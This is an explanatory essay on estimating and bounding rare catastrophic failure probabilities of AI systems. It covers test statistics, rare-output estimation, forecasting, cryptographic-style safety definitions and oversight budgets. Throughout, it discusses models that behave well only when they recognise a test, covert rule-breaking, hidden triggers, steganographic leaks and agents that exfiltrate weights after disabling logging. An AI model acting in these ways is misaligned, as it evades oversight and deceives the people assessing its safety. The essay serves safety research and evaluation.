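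For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, and has no opinion about the failure rate if there is a fault. The system then passes n tests. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a very low one would probably cause no failure in the next n uses. The worst case is a rate in between, which gives a 2.6% chance of a failure in the next n uses, compared with 50% without the initial confidence.

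The improvement is much smaller over a long deployment. If the system must survive a thousand times as many uses as it had tests, the worst-case chance of failure is 9.9%, hardly below the initial 10% doubt. Testing can rule out faults that would show up during the tests, but not rarer ones that could appear over the longer period of use. To claim a lifetime risk below one in a million for such a system, the assessor would need to start with a doubt nearly that small.

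### When the system recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that the system is as likely to fail in a test as in use. Unlike a valve, an AI system may be able to tell the two apart. Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it fails to recognise a share u of n tests. Only those u·n tests provide evidence, so the bound becomes 3/(u·n). With three million tests, the bound is 10^-6 if the system recognises none of them and 10^-4 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number of passed tests gives a bound.

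In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. In 83% of random pairs of one test and one case of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability of being a test. The human baseline was 92%. These figures don't measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

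In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. However, they also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, and they could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the drop. The rate in real use might therefore be higher than 0.4%.

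Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a harder example in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. A model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could fake the date if they thought of it. But the failure could instead depend on an input they cannot produce, such as the factors of a number that nobody can factor today, and then no amount of ordinary testing would reveal it.

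### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

ARC has tried to estimate such probabilities by using information about the model beyond whether it failed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a task where they could check the estimates. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. Each token (a word or character fragment) was drawn independently. The rare event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one.

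To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each type. They then chose target tokens, usually 256, with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use only about 2^16 (65,536) model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which works as follows:

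1. Construct a new input distribution that makes the target output much more likely.
2. Draw inputs from it and record which ones produce the target.
3. Weight each success by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. An input that has become a million times as likely counts as a millionth of a success.
4. Average the weights over all the inputs drawn.

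The two methods construct the new distribution differently. One uses gradients to find tokens that tend to favour the target, and adjusts each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that favour the target only when they appear together.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal state, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), takes the internal states just before the output and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

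Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert to these typical factors by which an estimate is too high or too low:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of five is small when the probability is 10^-9. But these figures include a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe. All the models were also tiny, and the failure tested was a single unwanted token, which is easy to filter out. The failures that matter would probably involve long outputs or many actions.

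Importance sampling did best here, but it only works if somebody can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Finding a well-hidden trigger in a model could be similarly hard, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD. QLD's weak point is its assumption that the two parts are independent, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. With many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling.

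Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide the rare event into a series of less rare ones. A probability of 10^-9, for example, can be written as the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. They start with a population of internal states, discard those furthest from producing the target, copy the rest and vary the copies slightly. They repeat this until the remaining states produce the target, then multiply the fractions kept in each round to estimate the event's probability.

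On the same small models, this method's estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities than QLD's but were more scattered. QLD tended to overestimate, and it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor probably would. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu also point out that the probabilities they treated as true are uncertain. At 10^-9, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four successes, which gives a standard error of 48%. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, some of which may not correspond to any possible text, and Parulekar and Liu say it does not formally certify safety.

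Three other papers, all from 2026, extend the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. It modifies the model's internal state to make harmful answers common, then reweights them as in importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* avoids sampling, but for networks with random weights instead of trained ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes a lower bound on the probability of harm from a fixed prompt. A lower bound can refute a claim of very small risk, but supporting the claim requires an upper bound.

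### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, Mila and the University of California, Berkeley, studied full-size models and extrapolated over the number of queries. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that seems to fail may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They call this frequency the query's elicitation probability. Testers can use it to see how close a query came to succeeding, rather than just whether it passed or failed.

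The forecast uses the most dangerous queries in a small test set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries it takes, on average, to find one that high.
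4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values tends to grow with their number. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has halved, and under the fitted law it halves again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then 10^-2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the worst in 100,000, even though a test set of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answer.

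Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On average, the forecasts for a specific harmful output were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

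The results were better in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking and self-preservation, though only on multiple-choice questions.

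Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt and people find new uses. If one query in a billion contained a hidden trigger that always caused a catastrophe, and no other query ever caused one, the test set would contain no trend to extend. The forecasts are more useful as a warning that a known kind of failure will become common than as evidence that an unknown kind will stay rare.

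### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof can give a much smaller number than any of these methods, but its premises may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The total probability is then

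P(X) = P(X given A)·P(A) + P(X given not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a proof bounds the risk at 10^-12, there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions fails, and in that case the chance of disaster is 10%. The second term is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3, a billion times larger than the first. The table shows what happens when the developers improve different parts of the case:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is not | Risk if it is not | Total risk |
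|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 1% | 10% | 1.001 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-12 | 1% | 10% | 1.000 × 10^-3 |
| 10^-12 | 0.1% | 10% | 10^-4 |
| 10^-12 | 1% | 1% | 10^-4 |

Making the proven bound a million times smaller barely changes the total failure probability. Even the 10^-20,000 from LawZero's chatbot example would leave it at 10^-3. The developers would do better to test the assumptions, or to limit the damage if one fails, for example by restricting what the system can control. A second argument can also help, but only if it does not share the first one's assumptions, for the same reason that correlated errors make a majority vote less reliable.

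*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. Some people feared the collider could produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The paper notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk, though physicists had not published such a figure. If the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were one in a billion, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total would be 10^-15, which is still very small but 10^25 times larger than the quoted figure. Physicists also had separate evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused comparable collisions for billions of years, but there is no such natural record for advanced AI.

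Mistakes of this kind are common even in careful work, and one affected the original theorem on prover-estimator debate. Wu and Hilton report minor bugs in part of their code, which they found after running the experiments, though they don't expect the bugs to have affected the results. These mistakes caused no harm, but they show that the chance of a flaw in a new argument is far higher than 10^-12.

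The 1% and 10% entered in the formula are judgements, and two reasonable experts could disagree about either by a factor of ten or more. The formula is mainly useful for showing which judgements the total depends on.

### Assumptions under public attack

Cryptographic proofs also depend on assumptions that might be false. When a designer says that an attack succeeds with probability 2^-128, this is usually conditional on some problem being hard, and nobody can justify a probability anywhere near as low as 2^-128 that the problem is easy. For almost fifty years, cryptographers have relied on the assumption that ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers efficiently. From that record, Littlewood and Strigini's t/(t+s) gives a crude estimate of about a 2% chance that the assumption fails within the next year. The figure should not be taken literally, because mathematical discoveries are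 not random failures at a constant rate, but a long record alone cannot justify a probability like 2^-128.

That record is still much better evidence than most AI safety assumptions have. Many people have had strong reasons to attack factoring, and anyone who succeeds can prove it by multiplying the factors. Weaknesses have also sometimes appeared before a practical break. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, twelve years before the first collision, so users had time to switch.

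By contrast, it was only in 2026 that Bengio and colleagues published their assumption that training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors. Outsiders usually cannot examine the weights of the most capable models, and an assumption about one model may have to be checked again for the next. A failed attack is also harder to interpret, because the attackers may have been less capable than the system.

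Developers could get some of the same benefit by publishing their assumptions in a form that others can attack. For instance, they could release models with hidden triggers and invite outsiders to defeat the method meant to detect the triggers. If the method survived several years of such attacks, the estimated chance that the assumption fails would be lower. However, the released models might still not resemble the one the developers want to deploy.

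### What safety engineers would change

Safety-critical industries have long had to justify systems they cannot test to the required reliability. They often do this with a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI use the term but leave out much of the method.

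Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. The developer builds a system, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, counts as safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want the case for an AI system to begin before training and continue until the system is retired.

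They also criticise how some AI safety cases use the engineering methods. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence without an argument for why that evidence supports it. The rule of three also requires such an argument, because a million clean tests support a claim of very small failure probability only if they resemble real use and the system could not recognise them as tests.

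Their alternative starts with a list of hazardous events. For each one, developers first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the residual risk. A named risk owner decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it, and a hazard log records these decisions. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

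For a claim of very small risk, this would make the second term of the formula part of the engineering work. The log could list each assumption in the proof, the evidence for it, and what would happen if it failed. One assumption might be that the model cannot tell tests from real use. The developers would measure this again for every version and withdraw any estimate that depended on it once the model became too good at recognising tests. Since the formula includes the risk if the argument is wrong, they would also have to show which safeguards would still work in that case.

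Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made.

Their proposals do not provide the missing probabilities. They suggest adapting safety integrity levels, which set a target for how reliable each safety function must be, but they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as advanced AI. Their example covers deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it gives several results only as "X%". A developer who followed their method would have a fuller list of ways the argument could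 fail, with people responsible for watching them, but would still have to judge how likely each failure is.

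## How to write a safety definition with explicit numbers

People can compare their estimates of a failure probability only if they mean the same failure, over the same period, against the same adversary. An asymptotic definition specifies none of these, because it describes behavior in the limit rather than any particular system. In the 1990s, cryptographers addressed this weakness in their own definitions by using explicit numbers. The same approach applies to AI systems, though some of the numbers are much harder to supply.

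### Concrete security

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) replaced the limit with a function of the adversary's resources. The full version of the paper (2000) counts the adversary's running time t, the number q of messages it gets the honest user to encrypt, and the total length of those messages. A scheme's "advantage function" gives the most that any adversary with a given combination of these resources can gain over guessing, so the scheme is no longer classed as simply secure or insecure.

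Cryptographic definitions with explicit numbers have separate limits for queries and running time because it is usually easier for an attacker to rent more computers than to obtain more encrypted messages. The older asymptotic definitions didn't need separate limits, since a polynomial limit on running time also limits queries.

Their analysis of cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way to encrypt long messages, shows what the numbers add. CBC uses a cipher that handles blocks of b bits. If an attacker's advantage against the cipher itself is at most ε, its advantage against CBC after n blocks is at most

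2ε + (n² − n)/2^b.

With 64-bit blocks, the second term reaches about 1 after 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, even for a perfect cipher. With 128-bit blocks, the term is only 2^-64 after the same number of blocks. Bellare and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so the user has to change keys before the term gets close to 1. A longer key would not help, because the limit comes from the block length. The user could not work out when to change keys from a proof that CBC is asymptotically secure.

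### What a reduction loses

The reductions behind security proofs usually lose some of the attacker's success probability, and concrete security keeps track of how much.

Bellare and colleagues work this out for two security games. In "find-then-guess", the adversary may see many encrypted messages but is tested on only one. It names two messages, receives the encryption of one, and guesses which. In "left-or-right", it names up to q pairs of messages, receives the encryption of one message from each pair, and must tell whether it always received the left message or always the right one. Switching the answers from left to right one at a time, much as Goldwasser and Micali changed one bit at a time, shows that the left-or-right advantage is at most q times the find-then-guess advantage.

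Suppose a designer has proved a find-then-guess advantage of at most 2^-40, and an attacker can obtain 2^30 encrypted messages, about a billion. The left-or-right bound is then 2^30 × 2^-40 = 2^-10, or about one in a thousand. To get a left-or-right bound of 2^-40, the designer has to prove a find-then-guess bound of 2^-70. Both advantages are negligible in the asymptotic theory, so it doesn't show this 30-bit loss.

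The loss is sometimes real. Bellare and colleagues constructed a scheme that sends each message unencrypted with probability 1/q. An adversary who sees one message gains only about 1/q from this flaw, but one who sees q messages has at least a 63% chance of finding one unencrypted. Similarly, an AI system that fails openly on one task in a million has about a 63% chance of failing openly at least once over a million tasks.

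In other cases, nobody knows an attack that exploits the loss, and it is unclear how much assurance the proof gives. Koblitz and Menezes (2006), in *Another Look at "Provable Security". II*, use examples to show how hard such reductions are to interpret. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016), in *Another Look at Tightness II*, complain that leading researchers often fail to take large losses seriously, even for protocols of practical importance. The complaint is fair whenever a designer proves a scheme secure with a loose reduction and then picks the key length as if the reduction were tight. If attackers solve the underlying problem with probability at most 2^-80 and the reduction loses a factor of 2^60, the proven bound is 2^-20. If the reduction loses a factor of 2^90, the bound is above 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about the scheme people use. The scheme may still be secure,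 but the evidence for that is then the absence of known attacks.

### AI definitions with numbers

Several recent definitions for AI systems state their guarantees in a similar form. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* bounds the chance of a harmful answer when some models in a group are unsafe. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security games for a general AI system, called an AIOracle.

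| | Consensus sampling | Nayebi's agreement | AIOracle games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main theorem bounds | The chance of a harmful answer to one prompt | The number of messages needed to agree | The failure probability of a system made of two parts |
| What is random | The models' sampling and the algorithm's own choices | The state of the world, under the agents' beliefs | Data collection, training, answering and the attacker's choices |
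| Adversary | Any models outside the safe group, with unlimited computation | None in the basic model | An outside attacker that runs in polynomial time |
| Does anything go to infinity? | No | No, but the bounds leave out constants | Unclear, because the definitions don't say what the time is polynomial in |

### Consensus sampling

The algorithm has access to k models, of which it assumes that s are safe, without knowing which. For any candidate answer, it can ask each model how likely it was to produce that answer. It makes up to R attempts:

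1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, decline to answer.

Suppose one model always produces the same image, which contains a hidden message, and the other models almost never produce it. The models' lowest probabilities of producing it are then close to zero, so the algorithm nearly always rejects the image.

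The theorem bounds the probability of a harmful answer by R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of drawing an answer times the chance of accepting it equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer. This cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all harmful answers bounds the risk of one attempt, and allowing R attempts multiplies that bound by at most R. The proof works for any set of harmful answers, so nobody has to specify what counts as harmful. Unlike majority voting, it does not need the models' errors to be independent.

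Raising R makes the algorithm refuse less often. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, it refuses with probability at most 0.9^R. Doubling R from 44 to 88 lowers this bound from just under 1% to below 0.01%, while only doubling the bound on risk. R therefore behaves rather like a security parameter, but it makes the refusal rate negligible, not the risk. No choice of R guarantees a lower risk than that of the safe models, unless the algorithm always refuses.

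The theorem also covers only one prompt. An answer can leak at most log₂(R+1) bits of a secret, or two bits at R = 3, but leaks can add up over several prompts. In the paper's image experiment, one of three sources hid a fictitious card number encoded in 67 bits. At two bits per answer, the bound does not rule out 34 answers revealing the whole number. The algorithm returned no tampered images in 30 prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate of returning them extends to 12%.

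The main practical obstacle is that two safe language models may phrase a long answer so differently that their overlap shrinks exponentially with the answer's length, and the algorithm would almost always decline. The algorithm is better suited to short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that tosses a coin to decide whether to decline or return one of the rejected candidates. The original theorem does not cover those answers, so a definition that allows them needs a separate bound.

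### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each agent has an expected value between 0 and 1 for each objective and updates it as the agents exchange messages. The agents agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1−δ. In the basic model, the agents are honest and perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so any difficulty they face should also affect less ideal agents.

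If each objective depends on a world with D possible states, the number of messages that suffices is of the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents, one objective, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the second term is about 1.3 × 10^8. Lowering δ to one in a million raises it to 1.3 × 10^16. The term is proportional to 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it, and a negligible δ would be infeasible. But this is only an upper bound. Nayebi's general lower bound, of order M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, does not depend on δ, so a method that needs far fewer bits might exist.

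For agents with limited computing power, the proven bound is far larger. In Nayebi's example, two agents start from shared beliefs and need only ε = δ = 1/2, but their messages must look roughly like those of ideal reasoners. The bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits, though it is again an upper bound and reflects the protocol more than people and AI systems in general. A separate lower bound concerns rare events. For any protocol in which the agents learn about each other by sampling, there are cases where handling a difference of size ν in their starting beliefs takes at least on the order of 1/ν samples.

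Agreement is also a weaker condition than safety. If the objective is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, each agent's expected value is the probability it assigns to a catastrophe. With ε = 1%, an agent that thinks the risk is zero agrees with one that thinks it is 0.9%. If all the agents have overlooked the same danger, they agree even at ε = 0.

### AIOracle games

Villa and colleagues describe an AI system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that answers a prompt. A rule φ determines whether an answer is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. They do not expect anyone to be able to program φ, and the definition only requires that each answer be either acceptable or unacceptable.

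The definition has two parts, completeness and security. A system is p-complete if it gives an acceptable answer with probability at least p when nobody interferes with it. Security is defined by a game in which a list of permissions determines whether the attacker may see the model, tamper with the training data, insert text into the context or send trial prompts. The attacker wins if the final answer is unacceptable, except in trivial cases, such as when it trains the model on a falsehood and then asks about it. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus 1−p, and the system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

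Because of the subtraction, a small ε does not by itself mean that unacceptable answers are rare. With p = 0.99 and ε = 10^-9, the advantage bound is tiny, but an attacker may still get an unacceptable answer about 1% of the time. For a catastrophic event, the relevant number is (1−p) + ε.

The paper's main theorem concerns a system in which one part proposes answers and another filters them. Each part is responsible for a different requirement, such as usefulness or harmlessness, so their failure probabilities add. If each part has p = 0.999 and ε = 0.0001, the whole system fails under attack with probability at most 0.0022. The published proof is a sketch, and it appears to need an assumption about refusals. If the first part proposes something harmful and the filter correctly rejects it, neither part has made an error, but the user gets an empty answer. The bound holds only if φ accepts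 empty answers or such proposals are rare. Anyone writing a safety definition must also decide whether a refusal counts as a failure.

Another of their results concerns a classifier that learns from n examples to tell cats from dogs, with a privacy guarantee that nobody can detect a change to any single example with an advantage above ε. If the training method does not depend on what the two categories are called, the classifier is right with probability at most 1/2 + nε. For negligible ε and polynomial n, it can hardly do better than a coin toss. But with an explicit ε of 10^-4, the limit is 60% for a thousand examples, and there is no limit for a million.

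### A worked definition

A concrete definition of AI safety can combine the useful parts of these examples. In September 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 AI agents running at once. Suppose a company runs that many copies of one model all year. The other numbers below are invented, but a real definition would need an entry on every line:

1. Harmful event: an agent copies the model's weights to a computer that the company does not control.
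2. Probability space: the weights are fixed. The year's tasks, the random choices the agents make when producing text, hardware faults and the overseer's random checks vary.
3. Adversary and its budget: the agents may coordinate through anything they can read and write. Outsiders may plant hostile text in up to 1,000 tasks a year, and spend up to a million processor-hours preparing it. Neither can predict the random checks.
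4. Overseer's budget: 200 full-time reviewers, who work 400,000 hours a year between them, and an automated monitor that uses at most 5% as much computation as the agents.
5. Exposure: 30,000 agents × 8,760 hours, or about 2.6 × 10^8 agent-hours.
6. Tolerated failure probability: 1% for the whole year.

The system is safe under this definition if, against every adversary within the budget on line 3 and with no more oversight than line 4 allows, the event has at most a 1% chance of happening at least once during the year.

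To see what this requires of each agent, let r be the probability of failure per agent-hour. The expected number of failures in a year is r times the exposure. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−r × exposure):

| Failure rate per agent-hour | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 263 | Practically certain |
| 10^-8 | 2.6 | 93% |
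| 10^-9 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 10^-10 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 4 × 10^-11 | 0.01 | 1% |

A failure rate of one in a million per hour would mean five failures a week across the fleet. Even the aviation limit of 10^-9 per hour leaves almost a one in four chance of at least one failure each year. By the rule of three, testing alone could support the last line only after the whole fleet had run for 300 years without a failure.

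This calculation loses a factor in the same way as the reduction from left-or-right to find-then-guess. Going from one agent-hour to the whole year multiplies the bound by 2.6 × 10^8, or about 2^28. A safety case for a single task therefore has to prove a bound about 28 bits tighter than the limit for the year.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each line of the definition affects whether the 1% means anything.

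The harmful event has to be something that happens in the world, whether or not anyone observes it. If the event were "the company records a transfer of the weights", an agent that disabled the logging and then transferred the weights would still satisfy the safety definition.

Line 2 fixes the weights because the company could pass with a bad system if the probability space included the training seeds. If one training run in 200 produced a model that was certain to steal its weights within the year, and the other runs produced models that never would, the average probability over runs would be 0.5%, which is below the limit.

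If the definition leaves out outside attackers, it could miss most of the risk. Suppose the agents fail with probability 10^-11 per hour on ordinary tasks, but on one in 10,000 tasks that contain hostile text. Ordinary work then contributes up to 0.3% to the probability of a failure during the year, while a thousand planted texts contribute up to 10%. Replacing the attacker's budget with "every efficient adversary" would not help, because that phrase has no meaning for a single system.

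A rate of 4 × 10^-11 per agent-hour is low enough however the failures are related, but it is necessary only if they are roughly independent. Suppose the rate is 10^-6 per agent-hour and all 30,000 agents always fail in the same hour or not at all. The expected number of failures is still 263 a year, but the chance of any failure in a year is only 0.9%, which meets the limit. If 30,000 simultaneous failures would do more damage than the same number of separate ones, the definition also needs a lower limit on the chance that many agents fail at once.

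If the definition set no budget for the overseer, the company could assume any amount of checking. Assigning a person to watch each agent around the clock would take about 131,000 full-time employees. The 200 reviewers on line 4 have about 5.5 seconds for each agent-hour. If they spend ten minutes on each agent-hour they check, they cover fewer than 1% of agent-hours, so a single bad hour chosen without warning escapes human review more than 99% of the time. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the monitor or from restrictions on what agents can do.

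Exposure can grow without any change to the model. With 300,000 agents and the same hourly rate, the yearly chance rises from 1% to almost 10%. The yearly chance can also rise without extra agents if faster hardware lets each agent do ten times as much in an hour, because the hourly rate will then probably increase. A limit per action would be more stable, provided that someone defines what counts as one action.

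The definition should also state the period and scope that the tolerated probability covers. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 39% over fifty years. If five companies each accept a 1% annual risk and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is almost 5%.

### Who sets the tolerated probability

The definition does not determine whether 1% is acceptable. It might be acceptable for the theft of weights that the company can make useless, but hardly anyone would accept it for an event that could kill millions of people. A company also has a reason to choose a high limit if it gains from deployment while other people bear most of the harm.

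Recent rules and proposals specify different parts of the definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines the harmful event fairly exactly. Its catastrophic risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But the law refers to a "material" risk of such an incident without giving a probability. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to define risk tiers and state when they consider a risk acceptable, but it largely lets them choose the levels.

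Capability thresholds are easier to test, since developers can measure whether a model helps with a given attack. They mostly determine when a company must add safeguards. They do not limit the chance that those safeguards fail, so they cannot replace the last line of the definition.

In 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a highly capable system. He named it the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped work on the first atomic bomb if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. For the fleet in the example, limiting the probability of losing control to three in a million per year would require a rate of about 10^-14 per agent-hour.

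At that level, the main uncertainty is whether the safety argument itself is sound. If a flaw in the safety case would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe, meeting a limit of 1% requires the chance of a flaw to be at most 10%. Meeting a limit of three in a million requires it to be at most three in 100,000, and no new argument about AI deserves that much confidence. A regulator who sets such a limit therefore has to expect developers to claim more certainty than they have, restrict what the system can control, or be unable to deploy it.

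It may help to divide the work among a public authority, the developer and an independent assessor. The authority could set the event, the period and the limit for the whole industry, and give each company a share of that limit. The developer would supply the bound, and the assessor would estimate the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. That way, the developer would not control the limit or the assessor's estimate, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

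### What an asymptotic version still adds

A concrete bound describes one system at one setting. It does not show what a stricter limit would cost, and that is where the asymptotic form remains useful. Suppose the authority lowers the yearly limit in the example from 1% to one in a million. The rate per agent-hour then has to fall by a factor of 10,000, from about 2^-35 to 2^-48. The cost depends on how the method's error shrinks:

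| Method | Resource | Growth as the error p falls | Increase for a 10,000 times smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random checks of a precise claim | Number of checks | log(1/p) | About 1.4 times |
| Training on random examples | Number of examples | 1/p | 10,000 times |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator's computation | 1/p² | 100 million times |

A developer who relies on random checks could easily accept the new limit, while one who relies on random examples would need a different method, even though their concrete bounds at 1% might have been identical. Consensus sampling has no such row because more attempts never lower the guaranteed risk below that of the safe models. To meet the new limit, the company would have to find safer models first.

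A regulator who wants to find out whether developers could meet a stricter limit needs to know how much work the present limit requires, as well as how fast that work grows as the limit tightens. The growth rate alone leaves out the constants, such as the 20 million human answers that doubly-efficient debate can need to settle one objection.
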